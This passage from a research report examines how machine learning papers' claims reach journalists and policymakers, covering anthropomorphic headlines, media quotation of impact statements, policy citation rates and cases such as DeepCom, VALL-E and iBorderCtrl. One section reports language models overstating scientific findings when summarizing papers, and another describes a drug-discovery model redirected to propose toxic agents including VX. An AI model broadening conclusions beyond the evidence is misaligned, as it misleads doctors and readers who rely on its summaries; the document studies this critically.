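The comparison with specialists also hid how narrow the task was. Kapoor and Narayanan object that the tools perform only a small part of diagnosis, which involves more than finding patterns in an image. Research papers had already made this kind of comparison, and Lipton and Steinhardt had raised a similar objection to their use of the phrase "dermatologist-level."

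### Human-like language in headlines

Headlines about computing research describe technology in more human terms than the papers do. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) compared 601,964 abstracts in computer science and statistics with the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news stories that cited some of them. The papers cover many topics besides machine learning.

The researchers looked at sentences containing words such as "system", "model" or "algorithm". They hid the word and used a language model to calculate how likely a human pronoun such as "she" was to fill the gap, compared with a non-human one such as "it". The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities. A score of zero means both are equally likely, and a score of one means the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. Most of this writing treats technology as a thing. The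 average score in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, which means the non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely.

Headlines scored higher than abstracts, even when Cheng and colleagues included only the papers that the stories cited. Between 2007 and 2023, scores rose in the papers but not significantly in the headlines. Researchers have therefore been moving toward the language people complain about in the press, and papers on language models use it most.

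The score reflects how a sentence is worded, regardless of whether it is true. High-scoring examples include a statement that language models "don't actually think", which is a warning against treating them as human, and a claim that an AI system defeated human players, which may be literally true. It's also unclear how much the wording affects readers. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Inie in which human-like descriptions did not necessarily make people trust a technology more.

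For application claims, a bigger problem may be that human-like wording leaves out the people involved. "AI finds missing people" doesn't mention the officer who chooses the photograph and decides whether to follow up a match. Papers often don't mention such people in the first place, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues found with fact-checking.

### When a chatbot writes the summary

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten language models summarize papers from leading science and medical journals, collecting 4,900 summaries. They checked whether each text contained a broad conclusion, which could be a statement about a whole group (such as "parental warmth is protective"), a result stated in the present tense, or a recommendation.

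By this definition, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, both when the researchers only asked for a summary and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
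| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Most models drew broader conclusions when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts, but this is limited reassurance because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they tested only with the simple request, produced 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the originals, and the difference narrowly missed significance.

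Peters and Chin-Yee also compared chatbot summaries of full-length medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the chatbot summaries. The gap might be smaller if the comparison were with summaries by university press officers, who have more reason to hype a finding.

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and a broader conclusion can still be true. In one abstract, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA turned this into a statement that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option", which could mislead a doctor. But changing "was associated" to "is associated" also counts as broadening a conclusion, and many readers wouldn't notice the difference.

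The researchers' university, Utrecht, said in its press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is for one model with one prompt, and it measures the breadth of the conclusions rather than their accuracy. Sumner and colleagues designed their method to catch this kind of change between a paper and its press release.

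Chatbots rarely turned findings into recommendations, the change that would matter most to a policymaker. With the simple request, the four older models did this in 1.5% to 3% of summaries, and they turned recommendations into findings slightly more often.

These results are from science and medicine, and the latest tests, in March 2025, used models that are now far from the newest. The results may not carry over to machine learning papers, whose abstracts are often already in the present tense. A better test for application claims would be whether a summary turns a hope into a claim about what the method does now.

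Professional writers have tried chatbots too. The press office of the journal *Science* spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could describe upcoming papers for reporters, an experiment discussed in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025). It didn't meet the office's standards, according to CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*

Readers may broaden a claim further. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate findings from psychology and medicine (*Generics in science communication*, 2026). Laypeople rated unqualified statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as more credible and applicable to more people than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings.

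This is direct evidence about readers, which is rare in this subject, but it comes from survey ratings and doesn't show how people act on what they read. "Our method improves diagnosis" has the same form as the sentence about statins. If laypeople read it the same way, researchers who assume everyone discounts such statements are mistaken.

### Is AI news uncritical or alarmist?

Older studies mostly describe AI news as favourable. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". More recent analyses have found more worry in the coverage.

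Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used software to identify sentences about risk, crime, weapons and similar subjects. The share of articles with at least one reference to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Articles also mentioned AI more often after the launch, which gave each one more chances to include such a reference, but references to danger also became more common relative to everything else.

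They then read 400 of the sentences about danger. AI was described as the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. In many of the others, it played a neutral role or helped to prevent harm. These proportions apply only to sentences about danger, so they don't mean that two-thirds of AI coverage was negative.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the newspapers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable but its consequences as uncertain. Magalhães doesn't think this excuses journalists, and argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of large technology companies.

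The older and newer findings can both be right, partly because the news changed. The British study dates from 2018, and many others covered several decades, so they offer little evidence about the period since ChatGPT. The studies also sampled different outlets. Several of the largest earlier ones relied heavily on *The New York Times*, while Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription-only sites and included tabloids and Indian news sites.

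The researchers also counted different things. If the head of an AI company warns that the technology could be catastrophic, a study that counts sources would record an industry voice, while one that counts mentions of danger would record a warning. Coverage can therefore include more warnings while still depending on companies as sources.

Neither kind of study reveals much about application claims. Both examine AI news in general, most of which isn't about a particular paper, so they can't show whether a reporter who does cover a paper checks the claims in it.

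### Preprints after the pandemic

Reporters used preprints heavily early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then cut back. Alperin, Shores and colleagues (2024), in *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic*, counted mentions of preprints in 92 English-language outlets from 2014 to 2023. By December 2023, mentions were 68% below the level projected from the pre-pandemic trend.

The researchers suspect that flawed COVID-19 preprints made journalists more careful. In earlier interviews, health and science reporters had told them that they checked preprints against other studies and consulted scientists who weren't involved. But mentions of journal articles were also 35% below trend, so caution about preprints can explain only part of the fall in mentions.

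The decline probably didn't extend to AI. Mentions of preprints from arXiv, where most machine learning preprints appear, were almost exactly on trend, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half. ArXiv also hosts physics, mathematics and other subjects, so growing interest in AI could have hidden a decline in other fields. The data end in 2023.

If reporters still rely on AI preprints, they may publish a story before any reviewer can persuade the paper's authors to tone down an application claim.

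### Writing for the public directly

Researchers can also try to reach the public directly. Since 2025, ICML has asked for a lay summary of each accepted paper, up to 200 words long, that a science journalist could understand. ICML suggests three steps, "Problem", "Solution" and "Impact", and advises authors to think of the summary as a movie trailer for the paper.

The formula could easily produce more application claims, because it has no step for limitations and its last step is to explain why the research matters. In ICML's invented example, researchers build a system that monitors methane from satellite images. The summary ends with the forecast that this "will help to quickly identify new methane sources", but the example doesn't mention any test.

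The pressure would be greatest on authors who claim no application in their papers. A researcher who has to explain to the public why a faster algorithm matters may mention uses in medicine or climate work, even after using ICML's standard disclaimer in the paper. Because authors are asked for the summary after acceptance, the paper's reviewers are unlikely to have checked it.

ICML's two real examples are more restrained and contain no promise of a social benefit. One describes DeCAF, a tool for applying what an image model has learned to new tasks, and ends with an invitation for people to try it on their own image problems. The other ends with what a theoretical result implies about how far training data can be compressed. Authors can therefore follow the formula without making an application claim.

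The DeCAF summary is also more cautious than its abstract. The abstract describes results that "significantly outperform the state-of-the-art", while the summary describes them as better than existing methods "in some cases". But the summary refers to the program's "internal understanding" of images, where the abstract uses more technical language. ICML tells authors to use metaphors whenever they can, which may make such changes common. Comparing lay summaries with their abstracts would show how often authors add a use that the paper never mentioned.

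Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, gives language researchers nearly the opposite advice about metaphors. When talking to reporters, they should explain what words such as "predict" and "reason" mean in context, or choose words that don't suggest human thought. If a reporter uses such a word, the researcher can acknowledge that it is a natural shorthand and then explain what the system can't do.

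Wilson also wants researchers to keep expectations realistic, because inflated promises have hurt the field before. According to a 1973 British report, AI had not had the major impact its researchers had promised, and funding cuts followed in the United States that decade. Wilson suggests that researchers talk about useful technologies that took years to mature, such as search engines and spam filters, and be ready to discuss harmful uses and explain what someone should have done differently.

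This advice draws on general guides to science communication, and Wilson doesn't test whether it changes what reporters write. Wilson also concedes that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. Still, researchers who want to show that their work can be useful are safer mentioning spam filters than promising a new benefit, because people already use spam filters.

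## How do journalists and campaigners quote the authors' own words?

Journalists and campaigners quote researchers to back up their own worries, to balance an otherwise enthusiastic story, to show that a company knew about a problem, or to show what the researchers wanted to build. Nobody appears to have counted how often they do this. Nanayakkara and colleagues studied what authors write in impact statements but didn't look at who quotes them. The closest work on the press, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, is about how AI news uses academic sources in general.

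The evidence here is therefore a set of individual cases, which show what can happen to a passage but not how often it happens. All of the cases involve work that attracted attention, so they leave out any paper whose authors kept quiet about a harm without anyone noticing.

### Admissions of risk

OpenAI's researchers began the long impact statement in their 2020 GPT-3 paper with benefits, such as better search engines and help with grammar, and spent most of the rest on harms. They said they did this to encourage work on the harms, "not because we believe the harms are necessarily greater".

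"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, says people could use such models for misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays. To judge how soon this might happen, the researchers monitored online forums where people discuss spreading misinformation and malware. They found talk of misusing GPT-2, the previous model, but few experiments and no successful uses after the spring of 2019. They concluded that the threat from the less skilled groups on these forums was "not immediate". They also estimated that the trained model could generate 100 pages of text for a few cents' worth of electricity.

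The researchers also tested the model for bias. They gave it the start of a sentence about someone's job, and for 83% of the 388 occupations they tried, it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than a word for a woman. For race, they generated 800 texts from each of several prompts, such as one beginning a description of a man of a given race, and scored how positive or negative the associated words were. "Black" scored lowest in five of the seven models they compared.

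They warned that their prompts had pushed the models to talk about race, and that even a fair historical account of slavery would score as negative.

The most damaging sentence that reporters later quoted came from a similar test on religion. In it, the researchers reported that the words "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions, and were among the 40 words GPT-3 most favoured for Islam. Just before this, they had reported that "ramadan", "prophet" and "mosque" were also more common with Islam.

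In July 2020, Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* quoted the researchers' summary that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". It reproduced their table of words associated with men and women and repeated the finding about race, but left out the warning about the prompts. For OpenAI's side, it cited chief executive Sam Altman, who had said the company was limiting access partly to do safety reviews before a full launch.

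Short news items can also leave out the caveats on good news. Axios was too generous to OpenAI when it reported that GPT-3 "seemed less prone to bias than earlier, smaller models". The largest model had done best on a test of matching pronouns to people, but the researchers called this preliminary evidence, and the differences between races had narrowed only marginally as the models grew.

A year later, Vox wrote in *AI's Islamophobia problem* (2021) that "OpenAI is well aware of the anti-Muslim bias", and quoted the sentence about terrorism from OpenAI's paper as proof. Vox didn't need the paper to establish the bias itself, because Abubakar Abid and other Stanford researchers had by then published stronger evidence. When they gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a", it continued with something violent 66% of the time, compared with 20% for Christians.

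TRT World's *Can an AI model be Islamophobic?* quoted the same sentence for the same purpose.

The quotation was accurate and mostly fair, since OpenAI did know that its model associated Islam with terrorism. But its researchers had measured which words appeared together, which is a weaker finding than that the model writes a violent story about Muslims two times out of three. The paper doesn't show that they knew about the violent stories when they wrote it.

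Vox then asked why OpenAI had released the model anyway. Sandhini Agarwal, who had carried out the paper's bias analysis, replied that because OpenAI was restricting access so tightly, "it felt like it was an okay thing to do". She also acknowledged that researchers studying bias had received access at the same time as some companies instead of before them, and added that "maybe that should change for future models".

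OpenAI had already reduced the bias by training GPT-3 further on 80 sample questions and answers. It wrote up that work before Vox published its article, so the article can't have prompted the work.

### Evidence of intent

A promise of benefits may be the quotation that hurts authors most. In September 2019, researchers at Beihang University and Microsoft posted a preprint about DeepCom, a system that reads a news article and writes a comment on it. They called automatic comments "beneficial for real applications" and suggested that a news website could use the system to start a discussion "from cold start", meaning before it had any commenters.

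The Register's *This won't end well* (2019) quoted both claims and pointed out that the researchers hadn't mentioned any malicious use. It also quoted a tweet in which Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described DeepCom as a technique "whose main uses seem to be trolling and disinformation". Tom's Guide's *Microsoft’s New AI Generates Believable Fake Comments For News Articles* also quoted the claim about real applications, and called DeepCom "the new horseman of the AI apocalypse". A leading language processing conference had apparently already accepted the paper, at a time when authors didn't yet have to write impact statements.

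The researchers posted a new version of their paper dated 1 October. Vice compared the two versions in *Microsoft Used Machine Learning to Make a Bot That Comments on News* and found that the new one no longer had a passage about encouraging readers "to share new information, and to debate with one another". Vice took this passage to mean that DeepCom "could dupe real humans into engaging with the article". The quoted words don't mention deception, so Vice was inferring intent. The inference is reasonable, because a site that fills an empty comment section with machine-written remarks has an obvious reason to let readers think that people wrote them.

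The new version of *Read, Attend and Comment* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) called the task "a new testbed for techniques of natural language generation" and warned that people could fake comments on a large scale "for purposes of political manipulation or persuasion". It also specified that the intended use was a chatbot that would openly present the comments as its own. Reporters described changes only to the framing, and DeepCom still consisted of one network that reads the article and another that writes the comment.

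Criticism may not have caused the revision. Microsoft told The Register that the September version was "a draft" and that the final one had been on its way. The Register's story is dated 2 October, a day after the new version, so it probably didn't cause the change, though complaints on Twitter could have.

Reporters quoted the new warning as well. The Irish Times' *Microsoft creates bot that generates fake news comments* accurately quoted the sentence about political manipulation, but wrongly told readers that the code was on GitHub, a site for sharing software, where anyone with the skills could use it. DeepCom had a project page on GitHub, but Microsoft never shared the code outside the company. The mistake mattered because the seriousness of the risk depended largely on whether the code was public. Vice had made the same mistake and corrected it.

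Vice also objected to the revision, saying that the researchers had acknowledged the risks without explaining how they would prevent harm. Labelling the comments in their own product wouldn't stop others from building a version without labels.

In 2020, campaigners objected to an application claim before the paper containing it had been published. In May, a university announced in a press release that Springer would soon publish a paper whose authors claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. In June, a large group of AI researchers and other experts responded with an open letter. The fullest account is in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and charities.

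The signatories wanted Springer to withdraw its offer to publish the paper, condemn "the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality", and admit that it had encouraged such work in the past. They asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. Springer later said that it had only been considering the paper for a conference and its proceedings, and that it had rejected it. The Partnership on AI doesn't say whether the letter influenced that decision.

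The Partnership on AI cites the affair as an example of how failing to consider the consequences of research can damage reputations. That explanation fits the publisher, but a better impact statement would probably not have helped the authors. The campaigners objected to the purpose of the research and wanted publishers to reject every paper like it. They feared harm from its intended use, which a paragraph on possible misuse wouldn't address.

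Critics can also quote a word that a whole field uses. 404 Media focused its 2023 story about the Kalluri study of surveillance patents on researchers' habit of calling people "objects". Pratyusha Ria Kalluri told the site that this language helps the field present itself as neutral and resist criticism. 404 Media didn't quote any paper's impact statement. Because the whole field uses the word "objects" this way, it is poor evidence of what any one author intended.

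The story also opened with the claim that the "vast majority of computer vision research leads to technology that surveils human beings". That overstates the study's findings, because its figures cover only papers cited in patents.

### Warnings and balance

Reporters who are worried about a technology can quote its inventors to give the worry more weight. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers introduced VALL-E, a system that can copy a voice from a three-second recording. Their paper, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, ends with a short passage on broader impacts, where they wrote that the model "may carry potential risks", such as "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker".

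PC Gamer's *This new AI can mimic human voices with only 3 seconds* set out the writer's fears about scam calls and deepfake videos, then quoted the researchers' passage almost in full. Readers could see from the quotation that the people who built VALL-E shared some of those fears.

TechRadar's *Microsoft has a new text-to-speech AI tool to wow and annoy us* quoted the same risks but reads more like a product story with some balance added. It called the researchers' discussion "concise" and added that banks use voice recognition to identify customers by telephone. This was more useful to readers than the original passage, which didn't mention who might rely on a voice to identify someone.

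PC Gamer also quoted the researchers' reassurance that "it is possible to build a detection model" to recognise VALL-E's output. This is a hope, although a reader could easily take it for a safeguard already in place. Seventeen months later, the follow-up papers *VALL-E 2* (2024) and *VALL-E R* (2024) still described such a detector as possible to build.

The press emphasized the risk much more in 2024. On its project page for VALL-E 2, Microsoft called the system "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. It then listed possible uses, including education, translation and accessibility, and repeated that the model "may carry potential risks".

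Reporters linked Microsoft's decision not to release VALL-E 2 to the risk of misuse. The Decoder used the heading "No release due to high risk of misuse", and TechSpot called the system "too dangerous for the public" in its headline. Microsoft may well have withheld it for that reason, but its statement first said that the system was research, and the statement's phrase "potential risks" is much weaker than "too dangerous".

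The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then repeated the headlines' interpretation in its monitor of news about AI incidents. The entry *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024) includes the TechSpot story and states as fact that Microsoft withheld the system "to mitigate misuse". The coverage is classed as a hazard, the monitor's category for harm that could plausibly happen but hasn't yet. That classification is sensible because cloned voices can deceive people, but Microsoft's acknowledgement of the risk doesn't show how likely the harm is.

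### Does being quoted make authors write less?

Researchers may admit less if journalists quote their admissions against them. Prunkl and colleagues warned in 2021 that researchers and their employers might play down some risks for fear of a legal or political backlash. The Partnership on AI added that researchers may worry about losing funding or having a paper rejected. It also suggested that companies could discuss minor problems at length to distract from risks in their main business.

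Vox quoted OpenAI's own paper to show that the company knew about the bias. Vox couldn't have done this if OpenAI had left out the test on religion. The person who had done the testing then had to defend the release to a reporter, which could discourage such testing. Similarly, if police arrested someone over a false match by the invented face-matching system, a lawyer could quote the authors' warning about false matches to argue that they had foreseen the harm.

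Nobody has measured whether this fear changes what authors write. Prunkl and colleagues presented an argument, and the Partnership on AI drew on discussions with researchers.

The VALL-E papers are a small piece of evidence against the fear that being quoted in the press discourages researchers from publishing warnings. After the press quoted the first paper's warning, *VALL-E 2* included a longer one. It says that the experiments assumed the speaker had agreed to the copying, and that any real-world version for new speakers should include a way to confirm that people approve the use of their voice.

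But the warning also became standard text. The passage in *VALL-E R* is nearly the same, and *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024), a paper on another speech system, contains the same sentence about risks with only the opening changed. Researchers may reuse it because it has already appeared in the press without causing much trouble, or just because it is convenient. Either way, they may not have thought about what is different in the new system.

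NeurIPS authors wrote less about impact in 2021 than in 2020, but the conference's switch to a checklist that year is enough to explain the drop.

Authors also write thin statements for reasons unrelated to the press. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funding body asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Most listed fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". This shows that inexperience can produce much the same text as caution, though the researchers may also have been cautious, since applicants for funding have a reason to make a project look safe.

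Researchers can also draw criticism by not mentioning a harm. The DeepCom researchers got into trouble partly because they promised benefits and ignored an obvious harm, and the press reported the omission. The VALL-E researchers named an obvious harm in general terms, and reporters mostly treated them as sources of a sensible warning. OpenAI published specific test results for a model that it then offered to customers, and had to explain itself.

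Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that authors are safest when they name a harm everyone can already see and keep the details vague. Fear of being quoted may discourage detailed testing, if it discourages anything, which would be a pity because outsiders learn most from such testing. A study could check this by comparing researchers' statements before and after the press quoted them with statements by similar researchers who were not quoted.

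The Partnership on AI also gives a good reason to leave out details, which is that a thorough account of misuse could act as a "roadmap" for people who want to cause harm. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that discussions of misuse in the forums they monitored rose and fell with media coverage of language models. News stories may have given people ideas, though the coverage and the discussions could both have followed the release of a new model.

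The opposing view is that impact statements are partly meant to be quoted. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a paper on the dialogue between AI researchers and ethicists, calls them "a kind of layman's guide to new AI-based technology". Prunkl and colleagues argue that early warnings let the public put pressure on companies and give policymakers time to prevent harm, since laws usually lag behind new technology. The Partnership on AI thinks early disclosure can protect researchers too, because a problem that comes out late may force them to withdraw their work or face a worse backlash.

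There is little evidence that outsiders have acted earlier because of a statement. Abid told Vox that the Stanford team came across GPT-3's violent completions while checking whether it could tell jokes, so OpenAI's disclosure doesn't seem to have prompted the discovery. But the disclosure did help Vox's reporter, who could ask why OpenAI had released a model with a known bias. The company explained its decision and admitted that it might do things differently. This is close to what Kou, Calacci and Lin mean by accountability, although OpenAI faced no penalty other than having to answer difficult questions.

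A warning can also go unheeded for a long time. On 25 August 2025, more than two years after the first VALL-E paper, Microsoft released the code for another speech system, *VibeVoice* (2025). Eleven days later, it removed the code because people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", which its notice didn't describe. The stated purpose gave the company a standard for deciding that something had gone wrong, but removing the code didn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

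The Partnership on AI advises authors to concentrate on what their own work newly makes possible, and to cite someone else's fuller discussion for the general risks of the field. This might make candour safer and more useful. The VALL-E researchers could have written that an impersonator now needs only three seconds of someone's speech. A reporter would have quoted that, and a bank that identifies customers by voice would have learned more from it than from a sentence about "potential risks".

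## How do policymakers use machine learning papers?

Policymakers rarely cite machine learning papers, according to the available counts. These counts cover only the references listed in policy documents, so they miss many of the ways a paper can reach policymakers. They also don't show whether an official read a paper or believed its application claims, and the evidence on that is limited to a handful of cases. Policymakers who do encounter a paper may take it as a warning, reject the idea behind it, or fund the technology it describes.

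### How often policy documents cite the research

Researchers can use Overton, a database of policy documents from around the world, to measure how often those documents cite research papers. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, matched it with 18,343,140 publications from 2010 to 2019 in Web of Science, a large index of research. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. The share was 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93% in mathematics and computer science, or 15,940 papers out of about 1.7 million.

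That 0.93% is a poor estimate for machine learning. It also covers both the rest of computer science and pure mathematics, which few officials have a reason to cite. The matching relied on DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers, so it missed every paper without one, including many from NeurIPS. The index covered journals and conference proceedings, so it would normally miss citations to preprints too.

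Policy documents had cited 5,238 of 1,226,112 conference papers with a DOI (0.4%), about a tenth of the rate for journal articles. The conference papers came from every field, so the low rate isn't evidence that officials avoid machine learning conferences in particular.

Citations also take years to build up. Policy documents had cited 6.47% of the papers from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019. Fang and colleagues' data end before the European Commission proposed the AI Act and more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

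The term "policy document" is also broad. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.7% of the 17.5 million documents Overton held in June 2025 cited any research. The share was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for those from intergovernmental bodies and 31.0% for those from think tanks. Many policy citations therefore come from organisations trying to influence policy rather than from policymakers.

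The figure for governments may be low because officials ignore research or because they read it without citing it. Overton's software also misses references in formats it doesn't recognise, particularly in Japanese and Chinese documents. Murat and colleagues can't tell how much each factor contributes.

Policymakers also often get research second-hand. If a think tank cites a paper and a ministry then cites the think tank, Overton records only the think tank's citation of the paper. A spoken briefing leaves no citation, and neither does a news story that an aide reads.

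Some researchers write policy briefs, which are short versions of their papers for officials. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) searched for published briefs written by the original paper's researchers and found 85, which they call the complete set. The journals they name cover energy, climate, cities, sustainability and the sociology of health, so an official who wants a brief on a machine learning paper will probably have to write it or ask a chatbot. When Wu and colleagues had language models write briefs, typical faults included leaving out key findings, inventing numbers or causal claims, and making vague recommendations. Those models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the faults may now be rarer.

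### Which papers get through

Policy documents disproportionately cite papers that researchers already cite often, according to earlier work described in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025). *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) found the same pattern in 149,557 articles from politics and policy journals. Citations by other researchers predicted policy citations more strongly than any other factor measured, with a standardised effect of 0.247. News coverage had a small positive effect (0.057), and mentions on the social network X had a small negative one (−0.040).

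Dorta-González suggests that policymakers see highly cited research as more trustworthy. That may be true, but the study has no data on what policymakers thought. Academics and officials might simply find the same topics important, and some people who write policy documents are researchers themselves. All the factors in the study together explained only about 16% of the variation.

None of these articles came from machine learning conferences. If the pattern holds there too, policymakers are most likely to see the field's most cited papers. Most of the highly cited papers in the Birhane study mentioned no societal need, so the papers policymakers see may contain fewer application claims than the ones reporters pick out, though nobody has tested this.

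Citation counts specific to AI suggest that policymakers see a lot of research before it is peer reviewed. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite a finding by Suh and Byrne that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. A method that ignores preprints would miss much of what these documents cite.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the leading international assessment of AI risks, relies on preprints at least as heavily, judging by one stretch of its references. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. It has 1,451 references, according to a summary by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Of 94 consecutive references, mostly on how AI models are built and what they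 can do, 48 link to arXiv and another seven are NeurIPS papers listed without DOIs. The rest include articles in *Nature* and *Science*, company reports and a consultancy's survey.

That run is from the most technical part of the report, so the share of preprints may be lower elsewhere. A paper cited with an arXiv link may also have passed peer review. For example, the same run lists an audit of dataset licences twice, as a 2023 preprint and as a 2024 journal article.

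Public comments to regulators also cite preprints. Anyone can submit a comment when a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 of these notices about AI, and found that 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research were to papers that were still preprints at the time. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The others haven't necessarily failed peer review, since many were recent.

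Commenters often cited their own organisation's work. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, but it suggests that regulators sometimes read a company's account of its own technology before independent peer review.

Politicians also choose papers along party lines. Furnas and colleagues found that only 5% of the papers cited by US congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both sides, according to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues. The study covered science in general, but if AI research follows the same pattern, the two fictional aides who wrote opposing memos on face recognition were unusual in citing the same paper.

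### What a citation is for

A citation in a policy document can reflect different uses of research. Mokarrama and Alhoori (2025), in *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents*, describe three that other researchers have identified. Research use is instrumental when a finding directly shapes a decision, conceptual when it gradually changes how people think about a problem, and symbolic when someone picks a study to support a position they already hold. They also cite an analysis of 885 policy documents in which about a third of the mentions of research summarised findings and about a third supported a policy claim. Neither figure shows whether the research came before the decision.

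Few policy documents centre on a single paper. To find training examples for their models, Wu and colleagues started with 140,000 pairs of a policy document and a paper it cited, and used a language model to select good examples in which the document centred on the paper. This left 639 pairs, fewer than one in 200. Policy documents probably cite most papers for one fact or one sentence.

An agency may respond to evidence without changing anything. Love studied 854 US federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text, according to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

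### A warning about toxic molecules

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a small American drug company. The company used a model to propose new molecules, normally rewarding it for predicted medical activity and penalising it for predicted toxicity. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

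The researchers made none of these molecules and didn't check whether anyone could. They showed that a tool for finding medicines could also suggest poisons, but designing a molecule on a computer is only one step towards a weapon. They called the result a "wake-up call" for their colleagues, while trying not to be alarmist.

The US standards agency, NIST, lists the paper as a reference in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. NIST wrote that as chemical and biological design tools improve, it will be important to assess whether people could use them for harm, such as "the ideation and design of novel harmful chemical or biological agents". This is close to what the paper supports, because the model did ideation and design, and NIST called for an assessment rather than claiming that such tools already make attacks easier.

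The researchers had tested the misuse they were worried about, which made their warning easier to use than most impact statements and gave NIST much more to work with than a sentence saying that the method "could be misused." But the reference to the paper doesn't show that it changed the guidance, since concern about AI and chemical weapons also had other sources.

### A lie detector for the border

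Between 2016 and 2019, the European Union put about €4.5 million into iBorderCtrl, a research project on faster border checks. One part was a lie detector. Before a trip, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam, and software would analyse small facial movements to estimate whether they were lying. The project ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

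In a 2018 article on its website, the European Commission promoted the project as a "smart lie-detection system" and said the software analysed travellers' micro-expressions "to figure out if the interviewee is lying".

The published evidence was thin. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, by O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, reported a test of the system the same year. About 30 people answered questions about a suitcase they had packed, some truthfully and some not, and the system classified roughly three-quarters of them correctly. The researchers called the results promising, which is fair for an early experiment. But people told to lie about a suitcase have little at stake and may not behave like a smuggler or a frightened refugee.

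Even if the system did equally well at a real border, most of the people it flagged would be honest. Suppose 100,000 travellers are screened by it and one in 1,000 lies. It would catch 75 of the 100 liars and wrongly flag a quarter of the 99,900 honest travellers, or 24,975 people. Border guards would have to question about 330 honest people for every liar they found.

The paper can't have persuaded the EU to fund the project, because the grant came two years earlier. The funders hoped the system would work, based on earlier work on a similar lie detector. This was defensible because research budgets are partly for testing uncertain ideas, although there was already serious doubt about whether faces reveal lies at all. The Commission's article is harder to defend because it described what the system was meant to do as something it could do.

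Outsiders struggled to check the project. Patrick Breyer, a German politician and later member of the European Parliament, sued for its internal documents, including its ethics reports, and in 2021 won access to only some of them. Readers could find the paper and the promotional article, but not the full discussion of whether the idea was sound.

### Emotion recognition in the AI Act

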